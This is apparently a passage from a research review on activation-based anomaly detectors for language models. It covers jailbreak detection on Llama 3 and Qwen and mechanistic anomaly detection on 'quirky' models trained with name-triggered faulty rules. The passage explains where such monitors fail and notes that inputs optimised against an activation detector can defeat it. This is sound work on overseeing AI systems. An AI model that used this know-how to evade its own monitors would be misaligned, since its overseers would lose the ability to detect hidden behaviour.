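On Llama 3, the jailbreak template was far more unusual than the harmful request. On the larger Qwen model, harmful requests were also unusual without the template. Min and colleagues suggest that the larger model represents harmful content more distinctly, but the test had no harmless requests matched to the harmful ones, so a difference in style or source could also explain the result. They also report that a detector calibrated on general instructions doesn't transfer to email or programming tasks, which need their own clean examples.

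Activations for the jailbreaks (the template and the optimised nonsense suffixes) deviated most in the first few layers, while those for plain harmful requests deviated most in the middle layers. This fits the idea that the early signal comes from unusual wording and the later one from meaning.

### Changed behaviour in "quirky" models

A model can also behave badly on a prompt that looks ordinary. In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual internal processing without assuming what causes it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used models trained to answer correctly when a question mentioned a name from one list and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned a name from another. They call these two modes "Alice" and "Bob".

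The detectors were fitted only to easy Alice questions and tested on hard questions with new names from both lists. A useful detector had to score the Bob questions higher without raising scores just because the questions were harder. The table shows AUROCs averaged over many detectors, including Mahalanobis distance on hidden states.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
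| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 (faulty rule not learned) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 (faulty rule not learned) |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 (faulty rule not learned) |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Three of Llama's low results are uninformative because the model hadn't learned to behave differently, so there was nothing to detect. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than chance on average. The science questions were also a poor test for both models, since nearly all the correct answers were "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones.

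The detectors separated Bob questions from Alice questions about as well when the faulty rule gave the correct answer as when it gave a wrong one, so even the good results don't show that activation outliers indicate wrong answers. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.83 when the two modes gave the same answer and 0.79 when they differed. In modular addition, which is arithmetic with remainders, Mistral's behaviour hardly changed between the two modes, yet the detectors still separated them well. The detectors were probably responding to the names, or to the model's recognition of which list a name came from.

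The first version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by relying on one word. EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, reported in an earlier update that adding more names made the task harder. With scores from all layers combined, Mahalanobis distance still reached an AUROC of at least 0.988 on Mistral for most kinds of question. It failed on science and sentiment, and did worse on sentence inference.

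Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions did better. One that combined Mahalanobis distance with the direction of greatest extra variation in the test questions averaged 0.94 on Mistral, versus 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance alone. Like the traffic ratio described earlier, this approach can help when the unlabelled data contains many examples of the behaviour being detected, as it did here.

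Using several density scores together may add little protection, because three methods succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks. Across datasets and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with those for a method that counts new sparse-autoencoder features.

Johnston and colleagues also trained a normalising flow on activations from the original Llama, before it had learned the faulty rules. The flow's density had an average AUROC of 0.58, while Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output vectors reached 0.74. On addition, the figures were 0.48 and 0.99. The output vectors therefore contained information that could separate the two modes, even where the density could not. Part of the difference probably comes from the reference data, because the Mahalanobis distance used a Gaussian fitted to the easy Alice questions,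 while the flow was trained on the original model's activations.

EleutherAI also tried Mahalanobis distance on images altered to fool a classifier. It detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance in one built to resist such images. The alterations targeted only the classifiers, but inputs optimised against an activation detector can defeat it too.
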